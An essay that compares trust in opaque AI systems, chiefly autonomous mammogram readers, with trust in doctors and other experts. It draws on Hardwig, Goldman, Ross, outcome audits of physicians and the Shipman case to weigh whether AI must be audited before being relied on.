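# Must an AI System Be Audited Before Its Decisions Are Trusted? The Comparison with Doctors and Other Experts

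## The question and the terms it needs

An AI system is opaque when its users, and often its makers, cannot follow all the steps that matter to its result. Most systems that now read medical scans or answer questions in plain language are opaque. Many people think nobody should act on such a system's output until someone has examined its inner workings or audited it. An audit is an examination of a system, its records or its makers, meant to find faults that ordinary use would not show. The same people rely on doctors, engineers and pilots every day without understanding how those experts reach their conclusions. Either there is a good reason to treat AI systems and human experts differently, or people should change how they treat one of them.

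A woman has a routine screening mammogram, a set of X-ray images of her breasts, and some days later gets a letter saying that they look normal. Either a radiologist (a doctor trained to interpret medical images) read them, or an AI system did and no human looked. In both cases, she has to decide whether to trust the result without knowing which shadows the reader considered, and the images would mean little to her if she asked to see them.

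The second version is no longer hypothetical. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced that its software had received the European certification it needs to report some mammograms as normal without a radiologist's review, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review* (2026). A product called ChestLink holds the same class of certification for chest X-rays, according to *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. However, in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies and concluded that they support AI only as a supervised aid to human readers.

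### Two audit demands and a rival view

There are three views here about what should happen before the patient relies on the AI system. The strong audit demand is that nobody should rely on an AI system's decision without first examining the system. Taken literally, this would require the patient to inspect the software herself, which hardly any patient could do. The weak audit demand is that somebody competent must have examined the system. The patient may then rely on that examination, much as she relies on the examiners who once passed her radiologist. The third view rejects both demands and holds that a good track record is enough. If the known results of the system's past readings are good, she may rely on the next one, whether or not anybody has examined the system itself.

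American regulators already apply something like the weak demand. In April 2026 AuntMinnie reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had rejected arguments for exempting radiology AI from a review that devices undergo before sale. The agency did not accept a broad claim that users can detect performance problems themselves. It was right to focus on that claim, because an examination beforehand would matter much less if clinics could reliably spot a failing system in daily use.

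The weak demand and the track-record view are similar in that both require someone to collect the system's past results and compare them with what later happened to the patients. They disagree about whether someone must also search for problems. Defenders of the track record accept results from ordinary use if there are enough of them, while defenders of the audit want someone to test the system on difficult cases or ask how its makers chose its training images.

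Di Nucci (2025), in *Trusting Experts?*, sees merit in both sides. If an AI system's advice is consistently reliable, people ought to trust it even without understanding it. But if nobody knows why the system gives that advice, opponents can easily contest it, which makes it of little use in settings such as policy-making. This second point concerns defending advice to other people. It matters less to a patient who only wants to know whether she is ill, though her doctor may later have to defend the diagnosis to a colleague or a court.

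### What makes a process opaque

The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that bear on whether the result deserves belief. Opacity is therefore relative to a person. The reading of the mammogram is opaque to the patient whoever does it, but it might be much less opaque to a second radiologist who heard the first one's reasons.

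The definition also leaves room for argument about which elements are relevant. Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof, where one reader treats a step as part of the justification and another finds it too trivial to state. Humphreys adds that philosophers have long disputed whether users of a scientific instrument must know what happens between input and output to know that its display is accurate. The dispute over auditing AI is largely the same. Calling a system opaque therefore does not imply that it is unreliable or that anyone has to inspect its internal workings.

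Humphreys distinguishes ordinary opacity, which study may remove, from essential opacity. A process is essentially opaque to people if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all its relevant elements. Computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they perform too many operations, too quickly, for any person or group to follow.

Scan-reading software adds a difficulty because it relies on a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units that each multiply the numbers they receive by adjustable weights and pass on a result. As Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues explain, such a network learns patterns directly from large sets of labelled images, without anyone programming explicit rules. The engineers write a training procedure and supply mammograms with known correct diagnoses. The procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs mostly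 match those diagnoses. The engineers understand the procedure thoroughly and can print out every weight, but they cannot tell from the printout why the network called a particular woman's scan normal. A single weight does not usually represent anything a radiologist would recognise, such as the edge of a lump.

Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who observes that deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) gives the right result most of the time. When it doesn't, Pearl adds, one cannot tell whether the fault lies in the program, the method or a change in the surroundings. More expertise may not help, because some of the opacity in machine learning does not come from the limitations of the people trying to understand it, as Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*.

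None of this shows that the radiologist is more transparent than the AI system. Transparency is the degree to which a decision-maker's workings or reasons can be known. Those who make the double standard argument say that AI is no more opaque than people and so should not face a stricter demand for transparency.

### Trust and reliance

The moral philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), asked what trusting people adds to merely relying on them. She answered that those who trust rely on the other person's good will. Kant's neighbours, for example, relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Trust, by contrast, can be "betrayed, or at least let down". Later philosophers often shorten this to betrayal alone, and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* objects that this drops the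 milder case. That case matters for medicine because a radiologist who hurries through a reading at the end of a shift has let the patient down, but "betrayal" seems too strong a word for it.

Good will has proved a weak basis for defining trust. Critics point out that people trust strangers without supposing that strangers wish them well, and that a confidence trickster counts on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes these objections and several repairs, including Zac Cogley's proposal that the truster sees the other party as owing good will. Trust can also be defined as reliance on a party whom one sees as answerable for letting one down, which keeps Baier's contrast without depending on anyone's feelings. Reliance here means acting on the expectation that something will work.

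Under these definitions, the patient can trust the radiologist but can only rely on the software, as she relies on an alarm clock. If the software misses a tumour, it has failed her only in the way a clock does. When software reads the scan, any trust she has is in people and institutions. A company that hid poor test results would let her down, and so would a clinic that ignored warnings about the product.

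Research on how people use AI draws a different distinction, between trust and reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats trust as a user's subjective perception of a system, and reliance as what the user does with each piece of advice. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) calls trust an attitude and reliance a behaviour, and cites experimental evidence that a task's difficulty and uncertainty affected how far people relied on AI systems but not how far they trusted them. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) observes that "trust" in computing often means no more than a willingness to rely, whereas philosophers add the belief that the other party ought to act well. So when *AutoSIGHT* (2025) cites studies in which people trust doctors more than medical AI, the finding may concern expected accuracy, answerability, or both. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust,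 and Teaming*, borrows a distinction from Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman between performance trust and moral trust. Performance trust concerns whether someone or something is reliable and capable, which is mostly what people want from machines. Moral trust concerns whether they are sincere and ethical, which people also want from each other.

Checking and trusting are also in tension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, past a certain point, the more one monitors people, the less one trusts them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* lists as an open question whether enough vigilance rules out trust altogether. A demand to audit AI before anyone trusts it is therefore best understood as a demand about relying on the system, though it may well also involve trust in the auditors.

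Trusting a decision is different from trusting whoever makes it. *AutoSIGHT* distinguishes a user's trust in an individual prediction from trust that the model will behave reasonably in general. A reader who is right about 99 scans in 100 is a good one to use, but could still be wrong about a particular patient's scan. Conversely, a patient can have good reason to trust a poor reader's suspicion once a biopsy confirms it. Trust in a decision-maker also depends on the subject. Someone who trusts a radiologist to read mammograms might not trust the same radiologist for advice about pensions, and Vara's certificate covers only scans that the software reports as clearly normal.

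### Four things to check

"Examining the system" can mean checking the answer, the inner workings, the track record or the organisation behind it.

Checking an answer means finding out whether this particular reading is right. The usual way to check a radiologist's reading is to have a second radiologist read the same scan. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, and each reading takes only 30 to 60 seconds, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a study of Norwegian breast centres. Two readers can still miss cancers. In the study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, ordinary double reading caught 105 of 115 cancers, and the software found the other ten. A radiologist can also check the machine's answer by reading the scan again, but doing so every time would use up the time saved, which is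 what made an autonomous system attractive. A normal result is harder to confirm than a suspicious one because surgeons don't biopsy a breast that looks healthy, so a missed tumour may be discovered only months later.

Checking the inner workings means finding out how the reader reached a conclusion. One can ask the radiologist for reasons, or use eye tracking to record which parts of the image the radiologist looked at and for how long. With the machine, engineers can cover part of the image and see whether the output changes, or trace which units in the network respond to which features. This can expose a reader that is right for bad reasons. Durán recalls an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A network that had learned to recognise a particular clinic's scanner instead of tumours would have the same defect, and might score well until it was used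 at another clinic.

The track record is the part of the radiologist's work that American law already inspects closely. The mammography rules in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, oblige every facility to compare its readings with later pathology results at least once a year, for each doctor individually as well as for the group. The facility must work out three figures:

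- the percentage of patients with a positive mammogram who receive a cancer diagnosis within a year
- the number of cancers found per 1,000 patients screened
- the percentage of screening mammograms that lead to a recall for more images

A clinic could calculate all three figures for a machine. They would be behavioural evidence, meaning evidence from what a system does in tests or in use. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually yields true beliefs, so for them such figures are almost all that matters.

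However, an AI system's record may partly belong to the people who work with it. A Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI support, and counted interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a result no worse than double reading, according to HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). But the software only scored each scan from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist then read the scans that scored 9 or below, and two read the rest, as AusDoc explains in *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The good result therefore belongs to the software and the radiologists together, and is much weaker evidence about software that clears scans alone.

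A patient who can judge none of the other three can still look to the organisation. A hospital and a regulator oversee the radiologist. Under the same American rules, a facility must keep a record of serious complaints for at least three years and pass unresolved ones to its accreditation body. If the FDA finds the quality of the mammography poor enough to endanger health, it may require the facility to notify the patients. The equivalent questions for the machine are how the company gathered its training images, who tests each update, and whether clinics hear about failures elsewhere. A regulator's approval provides some of this information. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) counts 1,430 American authorisation records for AI devices up to the end of 2025, and cautions that they do not measure benefit to patients. Of the 740 companies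 on the list, 502 had a single authorised device, so an outsider has few other products by which to judge them.

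## Why people trust doctors and other experts they cannot check

A woman whose radiologist reports a normal mammogram usually believes it without checking. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that believing an expert is often more rational than working things out for oneself. He rejected the view that rational people believe only what they have evidence for, which would make her belief look irrational, along with most of the beliefs that people get from doctors, mechanics and weather forecasters.

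### Hardwig's argument

Hardwig, a philosopher, believed that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding, and that relativity physics is correct. He did not have the evidence for any of these beliefs. He could imagine collecting it for any one of them, but not for all, because there is too much to learn in one lifetime.

The argument starts from two people. A radiologist has good reasons to believe that a scan is normal, namely what the scan shows and what years of training have taught about such scans. The patient has no such reasons. She may, however, have good reasons to believe that the radiologist has good reasons. Hardwig asks whether that is enough to make her own belief rational, and he makes the case as unfavourable to her as he can by assuming four things:

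- She has not made the inquiry that would give her the evidence.
- She is not competent to make it, and perhaps never could be.
- She cannot judge the merits of the evidence that the expert's inquiry produced.
- She may not even understand that evidence, or how it supports the conclusion.

Hardwig argues that her belief can still be rational. In any complex culture, people together know far more than one person could learn, so most beliefs rest on other people's evidence. If such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, a conclusion Hardwig thinks nobody should accept.

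Hardwig also makes the stronger claim that the patient would be less rational if she spent an evening reading about breast imaging and then made up her own mind about the scan, because she would be replacing a trained judgement with an untrained one. She may still raise objections, but only someone with the radiologist's training can tell whether they are any good.

A layperson can still reasonably refuse to believe an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to her than to other radiologists, who can test a biased colleague's argument on its merits. Hardwig also concedes that she cannot settle a question by deferring to experts when the best of them disagree, or when she cannot find out who the experts are.

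Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. A radiologist likewise trusts the physics of the scanner without checking it.

An obvious objection is that this trust is blind. A patient who cannot assess a radiologist's reasons seems unable to tell a good radiologist from a confident fraud. Hardwig partly concedes this, saying that a layperson's questions would expose only the more obvious quacks, and that asking other doctors about the radiologist just makes the patient depend on more experts.

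Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argues that a layperson can lack an expert's reasons and still have her own reasons for thinking that the expert has them. If you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while a stranger names the colours of the passing cars, you may well believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. What you learned about the stranger is enough to change what you should believe, even though you learned nothing about the traffic.

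*Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* goes further and rejects Hardwig's claim that the layperson has no evidence at all. It argues that her reasons for thinking the expert well informed are themselves evidence. The dispute is partly about the word "evidence". Hardwig expected it, and thought that most of his argument would survive whether or not such reasons count as evidence. It matters more to the patient how many such reasons she can get.

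### What a patient can find out

Goldman lists five sources of evidence for a layperson who must choose between two disagreeing experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. Someone deciding whether to trust a single radiologist or AI scan reader can use the same sources.

Arguments help a patient least, because most of what a radiologist would say to defend a reading relies on facts she cannot check. Goldman suggests that she could watch two experts argue and favour the one who answers every objection if the other does not. But he warns that polish is easily mistaken for knowledge, and Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to beat genuine experts every time unless the experts are skilled debaters too. An AI scan reader that prints only "normal"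 gives her no argument to judge, and although a chatbot does give arguments, its fluency is the kind of sign that Goldman and Levy distrust.

The agreement of other experts is better evidence, provided that they did not simply copy each other. Suppose a reader flags 90 of every 100 scans that contain a cancer and 10 of every 100 that do not. A flag from this reader is then nine times as likely if there is a cancer as if there is none. If a second reader is equally good and works independently, two flags are 9 × 9 = 81 times as likely. But if the second reader copies the first, the second flag was bound to follow whether or not there was a cancer, and the figure stays at nine. In general, the second flag multiplies the first figure by

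P(second flags, given that the first flags and there is a cancer) ÷ P(second flags, given that the first flags and there is no cancer).

When this ratio is 1, the second opinion adds nothing. Goldman concludes that a layperson cannot just go by the number of experts on each side. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not always true. The warning about copies applies especially to software. A second copy of the same product will normally repeat the first one's mistakes, and two products trained on the same scans may share many mistakes.

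Credentials are the easiest thing for a patient to look up. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, since examiners pass candidates who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. Di Nucci points out that qualifications are only evidence of expertise, so a person could have the expertise without the certificate. For an AI system that reads scans, the nearest equivalent is a regulator's approval, and its value also depends on what the examiners looked at.

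A patient can also ask who gains from the answer. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The same test applies to AI, because the software's maker has a financial interest in the answer and often pays for the trials.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best source of evidence about experts. He argues that laypeople can check an expert's past answers without having the expert's knowledge, because a question that is hard at one time can be easy later. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see. Similarly, a patient cannot tell whether her scan shows a tumour, but a year or two later it may be obvious to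 everyone that it did.

A patient sees only her own result, however, and one correct reading is weak evidence that the next will be correct. She needs someone to collect thousands of results for both the radiologist and the software. Goldman adds that once people have verified a few experts in this way, they can reasonably place some trust in the people those experts train.

Levy accepts that people use criteria like these but doubts that they can help anyone who does not already know whom to believe. For example, judging whether a field's agreement is independent enough requires knowing how much its members ought to rely on each other, which takes expertise in the field. Levy concludes that laypeople use the criteria mainly to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. A patient who trusts her hospital can extend that trust to its radiologists, but whether she is right to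 do so depends on how well the hospital and its overseers have checked them.

### How others audit doctors

Many people audit doctors on the patient's behalf. To practise in the United States, medical graduates must also pass the three-step United States Medical Licensing Examination, and the state boards that issue licences rely mainly on its scores. Specialists then usually seek certification. The American Board of Internal Medicine, which certifies specialists in adult medicine, lets them keep their certificates by sitting an examination every ten years or, since 2022, by answering up to 30 open-book questions a quarter, with a pass or fail after five years. Hospitals also run peer review, in which colleagues go over a doctor's cases, especially those that ended badly.

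An examination is useful to patients only if its scores help predict how they will fare. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors' licensing scores with hospital deaths in Pennsylvania. The data covered 150,907 patients treated by 1,744 doctors in 170 hospitals between 2017 and 2019 for heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic lung disease. Of these patients, 4,021 died in hospital. The researchers adjusted for age, illness and other characteristics of the patients, doctors and hospitals.

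A score one standard deviation higher, roughly the difference between an average doctor and one who outscores five in six, was associated with 6% lower odds of death (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%). At the average death rate, that means about 25 deaths per 1,000 patients instead of about 27. The effect is small for any one patient but large across a country's hospitals, if the scores reflect better care. The study cannot prove that they do, because nobody assigned patients to doctors at random. Goldman's question about interests also applies, since the study came from within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which controls access to the examination data.

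Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, compared two ways of judging new doctors. They followed 6,898 hospitalists, doctors who care for patients in hospital, through 455,120 patient stays. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of the certification examination had an 8.0% lower death rate within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter. The ratings doctors received at the end of residency, their supervised training after medical school, predicted none of the outcomes. On this evidence, a standard test with known answers was a better guide to patient outcomes than ratings based on watching doctors work.

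The evidence for the newer quarterly questions is weaker. ABIM (2025), the internal medicine board, announced a study of more than 4,000 hospitalists in which the top-scoring quarter had 4.1 fewer deaths per 1,000 hospital stays than the bottom quarter. *Marketing Disguised as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved*, a hostile commentary, objects that the doctors had volunteered for the scheme, that three of the study's authors worked for the board, and that the deaths occurred in the two years before the doctors answered the questions. Because of that timing, the study cannot show that the questions improve doctors. The timing is less of a problem for the claim that scores reveal which doctors are better, which is what a patient wants to know.

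According to the commentary, the two middle quarters had 3.8 and 3.9 fewer deaths per 1,000 than the bottom quarter, so nearly all of the difference lay between the bottom quarter and everyone else. If that pattern is real, such tests are better at identifying weak doctors than at ranking good ones, and identifying weak doctors is what a licensing body most needs to do.

Other audits count what happens to patients. New York State has published the death rates of named heart surgeons since the early 1990s, although critics fear that surgeons respond by turning away the sickest patients. A raw death rate would be unfair to a surgeon who takes on difficult cases, so statisticians adjust for risk. The article *Debate*, on ways to monitor surgeons, describes a chart that keeps a running total and adds a score after each operation. Let *p* be the patient's expected risk of death, and let *R* be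 the rise in the odds of death that the chart should detect, such as 2 for a doubling. The scores are:

- log[*R* ÷ (1 − *p* + *Rp*)] if the patient dies
- log[1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *Rp*)] if the patient survives

With *R* = 2, the death of a patient who had a 2% risk adds 0.67 to the total, while the death of a patient with a 30% risk adds only 0.43. Each survival subtracts a little. When the total passes a limit fixed in advance, someone investigates. The total can never fall below zero, so a surgeon's years of good results cannot offset a recent run of deaths. Anyone who relies on an AI system's long record would want the same safeguard.

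England uses charts like these to monitor whole hospitals. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* traces them to work on children's heart surgery in Bristol that a public inquiry commissioned in 1999. Since 2007 a team at Imperial College London has checked death rates for 122 diagnoses and procedures every month and alerted hospitals whose rates look too high. According to *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, these alerts were critical in detecting problems at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust, where an investigation then found severe failings in emergency care.

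A profession can also combine certification with outcome data. *Trends in the Outcomes of Advanced Hepatobiliary‐Pancreatic Surgery* reports on major liver, bile duct and pancreas operations in Japan, which has both a national database and a certificate for surgeons. In 2020, the adjusted odds of a patient's death were 48% lower with certified surgeons and 33% lower with uncertified ones than with uncertified surgeons in 2014. The certificate seems to identify safer surgeons, but something also made the uncertified ones safer.

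These audits all check doctors' answers and their patients' outcomes, and none tries to trace every step in a doctor's thinking. People's trust in doctors therefore supports the weak audit demand, that somebody competent must have examined the decision-maker, but not the strong one.

### Harold Shipman

Audits of doctors can also miss serious harm. Harold Shipman was a popular family doctor in Hyde, near Manchester. In January 2000 a jury convicted him of murdering 15 of his patients, and a public inquiry led by the judge Janet Smith later concluded that he had killed 215 people between 1975 and 1998. Most were elderly women, and he usually killed them by injecting an opiate.

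Nearly everything a patient could have looked up about Shipman was favourable. He had the right qualifications and a long list of loyal patients. A court convicted him in 1976 of forging prescriptions to feed his own addiction to the painkiller pethidine, but the regulator allowed him to go on practising. Before a cremation, a second doctor had to confirm the cause of death. These doctors largely accepted what Shipman told them, so the check depended on his honesty.

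In March 1998 Linda Reynolds, a doctor at a practice near Harold Shipman's, told the coroner that too many of Shipman's patients were dying. The police investigated and found no case. Shipman killed three more people before his arrest that September. The arrest came about because he had forged the will of a victim whose daughter was a solicitor.

The death certificates he signed contained the figures that would have exposed him. In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2003) applied a chart similar to the surgeons' to those deaths. They found that routine monitoring could have raised the alarm in the mid-1980s, more than ten years before his arrest. Nobody did this monitoring or compiled a record of his results, though his patients thought his record was excellent.

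But monitoring death rates alone would not have shown that Shipman was a murderer. Spiegelhalter recalls in *The Art of Statistics* (2019) that a trial of such a system soon picked out a family doctor with an even higher death rate than Shipman's. This doctor worked in a south-coast town full of retirement homes and took trouble to help patients die at home instead of in hospital. Investigators could use death rates to decide which doctors to look at more closely, but they would need to examine the patients' notes, the drugs and the circumstances of each death to tell a murderer from an unusually conscientious doctor.

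### When experience makes an expert

Patients who cannot see a doctor's track record often rely on the doctor's long experience instead. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when this is reasonable. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and others whose quick decisions were often right. They agreed that a person's intuitions deserve confidence only if the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and the person has had a good chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

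Firefighters who command crews at burning buildings meet both conditions. Fires behave in fairly regular ways, and a commander finds out within minutes whether a decision worked. People who pick shares for a living do not meet both conditions. Share prices already reflect the information available to them, so that information predicts very little about whether a share will beat the market, and even a lifetime of practice can teach them little about picking winners. Both groups can feel equally sure of themselves, and Kahneman and Klein concluded that experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

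The signs of cancer on a scan are regular enough for radiologists to learn, but radiologists get poor feedback. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman contrasts them with anaesthetists, who see the effects of their actions almost at once, while radiologists hear little about the diseases they fail to detect. American law partly makes up for this by requiring mammography clinics to compare their readings with pathology results every year. This audit is also one of the few ways a radiologist can learn from a missed tumour.

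During training, an AI scan reader is given the correct answer for every image, which is far more feedback than any radiologist receives. But once it is in use, the feedback stops unless somebody collects the results and acts on them.

### Ross's proposal for opaque AI

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, proposes that people use opaque AI on much the same terms as they defer to experts. Other writers had asked whether AI should have to explain itself as well as an ordinary person can. Ross thinks experts are the better comparison, because no doctor can fully explain a diagnosis to someone without medical training. Patients accept the diagnosis anyway because they know that, where institutions work well, nobody becomes a doctor without the necessary expertise.

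In Ross's view, people mostly want transparency as a sign that a system is trustworthy. If there is another way to establish that, the system can remain opaque. Ross speaks of trusting AI, but the argument concerns accuracy and certification, so what it supports is reliance. For uses where a mistake could do serious harm, Ross turns Hardwig's conditions into three criteria:

1. Neither people nor transparent models have performed the task on the scale on which the opaque system will perform it.
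2. Transparent models cannot in practice perform the task.
3. Nobody can explain the opaque system satisfactorily in the time that the task allows.

A use meets the third criterion only if the system really cannot be explained. A company that could explain its product but does not want to pay for the work does not meet it. Even when a use meets all three criteria, Ross would allow it only if the benefits of success outweigh both the harm from failure and the harm from leaving the task undone. Ross would also keep people involved to watch for bias.

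Ross says these criteria rule out many of the most notorious uses of opaque AI. The troubling cases in the paper include software that scores offenders on their risk of committing another crime, screens job applicants or decides on loans. People have long made such decisions, so a new system would have to operate on a scale they never attempted. It would also have to do something no transparent model could do as well. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Ross quotes, wrote in 2019 that she had yet to find a high-stakes task that needed a black box. If Rudin was right, the second criterion would have excluded every such use known at the time. Ross is less sure that transparent models can always keep up, and hopes to make room for opaque AI in areas such as medicine, storm prediction and the food supply.

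Taken literally, the first criterion excludes reading mammograms, a medical task the criteria might have been expected to allow. Radiologists already read screening mammograms for whole countries, though a country with too few radiologists could reply that nobody there is doing the work on the scale required. The difficulty arises because Ross has changed Hardwig's comparison. Hardwig compared the patient with the radiologist, and by that standard the patient is in the same position with the software, since she meets all four of his conditions. Ross compares the software with everyone who might do the job instead, including the radiologist.

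Building criteria out of Hardwig's conditions has a deeper problem. Those conditions describe how little the layperson knows, and she meets all of them even when she faces a quack. It is rational for her to believe a real doctor because she also has reason to think that the doctor has good reasons. Similarly, Ross's criteria can show that an opaque system would be useful because nothing else can do the job, but not that it works.

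People who cannot check an expert's competence can rely on professional bodies, which certify doctors and lawyers and can withdraw the certificate. Ross sees the beginnings of something similar for AI in standards organisations such as the IEEE and the ISO, but admits that the human institutions earned their standing over a long history of success, whereas AI has a short and chequered one. One suggestion is to measure an AI system's history in epochs, meaning complete passes through its training data, instead of in years. Ross calls such ideas highly speculative, and this one is unconvincing because repeated passes through the same scans add no new patients.

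A more promising suggestion is for developers to build several systems with different designs and training data, and see whether they reach the same decision. Goldman's calculation shows why this could work, but also that the systems' agreement adds very little evidence that a decision is right if they all make the same mistakes on the same scans.

Even a successful certificate for software would be based on different evidence from a doctor's. Hardwig insists that a chain of people relying on each other's word must end with someone who has the evidence. When a radiologist reads a mammogram, the chain ends with a person who has looked at the woman's scan and can say what it shows. When software clears the scan on its own, no person has looked at it, and the chain ends with the engineers and regulators who tested the product. Their evidence is how often its answers on other scans were right.

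## Whether human judgement is easier to see into than a machine's

A patient can ask her radiologist why her mammogram looks normal and expect an answer. Many people take this as a reason to trust doctors more than opaque software. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) reply in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people are often wrong about what led them to a decision. They suspect that critics overestimate how transparent people are and so hold AI to an unrealistically high standard.

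The philosopher Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument in two premises:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.

The conclusion is that the worry is a mistake. Hill disputes premise 2, arguing that hidden processes could be more dangerous in AI than in people. Premise 1 is a factual claim, and psychologists and AI researchers have gathered much evidence about it.

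### Dennett's three stances

Zerilli and colleagues say that nobody needs to be able to follow every step inside a neural network. To explain why, they use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three "stances", which are ways of explaining what something does.

From the physical stance, one explains a radiologist's reading by the light that reached the eye and the chemistry of the brain cells that responded. From the design stance, one explains it by how parts work together, such as how the visual system picks out edges. From the intentional stance, one ignores the machinery and explains the reading by beliefs and desires. For example, the radiologist believed that a shadow was a harmless cyst because its edge was smooth, and wanted to spare the patient a needless biopsy.

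People nearly always explain each other from the intentional stance, which means by citing beliefs and desires. In an example from Zerilli and colleagues, Mary stays in on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. This explanation is good even though it leaves out everything that happened in her brain. Her friends would have no use for a full account of her brain cells, and courts don't ask judges for that kind of account of their own decisions.

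Zerilli and colleagues conclude that software that makes or supports such decisions should provide the same kind of explanation. A driver might learn from an insurer's program that long experience lowered the predicted risk of an accident, that frequent night driving raised it, and that fewer night trips would have qualified the driver for the cheapest rate. Engineers can already estimate how much each factor counted in many opaque systems.

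This shows that a machine's explanation can take the same form as a person's, but not that it is as accurate. An explanation can leave out almost everything and still be useful if the factors it mentions made a difference to the decision. If Mary says she skipped a party because of the cost, but really stayed in to avoid someone, her friends will wrongly expect to see her at the next free one. So premise 1 depends on how often the reasons people and machines give are the ones that led to their decisions.

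### Why human decisions feel easier to understand

Most people would probably say that they understand a radiologist better than a scan-reading program. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) tested whether they do. In each of three experiments, about 400 people recruited online considered either a human expert or an algorithm doing the same job, and rated how well they understood the decision process from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Half of them first explained in detail how the expert or algorithm decides, an exercise known to reveal gaps in what people think they know.

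| Job | Human expert | Algorithm | Human expert, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a defendant will reoffend | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Assessing job applicants from video interviews | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosing disease from an MRI scan | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Having to explain the radiologist's work lowered the average rating by 1.75 points, compared with 0.56 for the algorithm. This removed most of the radiologist's apparent advantage.

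Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would do the job themselves and assume the expert does the same. To test this, they asked some participants to describe how they differed from a radiologist before giving their first rating. Participants who skipped this step became less confident that they understood the radiologist after trying to explain, with ratings falling by 1.06 points. The fall was only 0.36 points among those who completed it, because they had claimed less understanding to begin with. Thinking about how they differed from an algorithm did not significantly change how much participants overrated their understanding of the algorithm.

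*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports the same illusion in five experiments on medical decisions with 2,699 people. In a conference poster by Cadario (2020), people rated their understanding of a human provider at 5.31 out of 7 and of an algorithm at 4.20. After a brief intervention, the ratings were almost level, at 5.79 and 5.71. The poster also reports that people overestimate how well they understand doctors' decisions.

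These experiments weaken one reason for believing that radiologists are transparent, which is that their decisions feel easy to understand. They do not measure how transparent radiologists are. The science writer Emma Young suggests in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable* (2022) that a successful career may also lead people to trust an expert who does not explain their decisions.

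The participants were also laypeople. People are better at imagining themselves in someone else's place the more alike the two are, and radiologists have much the same training. A radiologist's feeling of understanding a colleague may therefore be partly justified, even if the patient's is not, but nobody can imagine themselves in the place of a neural network.

### How well people know their own reasons

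The radiologist may not know why the scan looked normal. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published a set of small studies suggesting that people often do not know why they did something. In one of them, 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it had influenced them, virtually everyone denied it.

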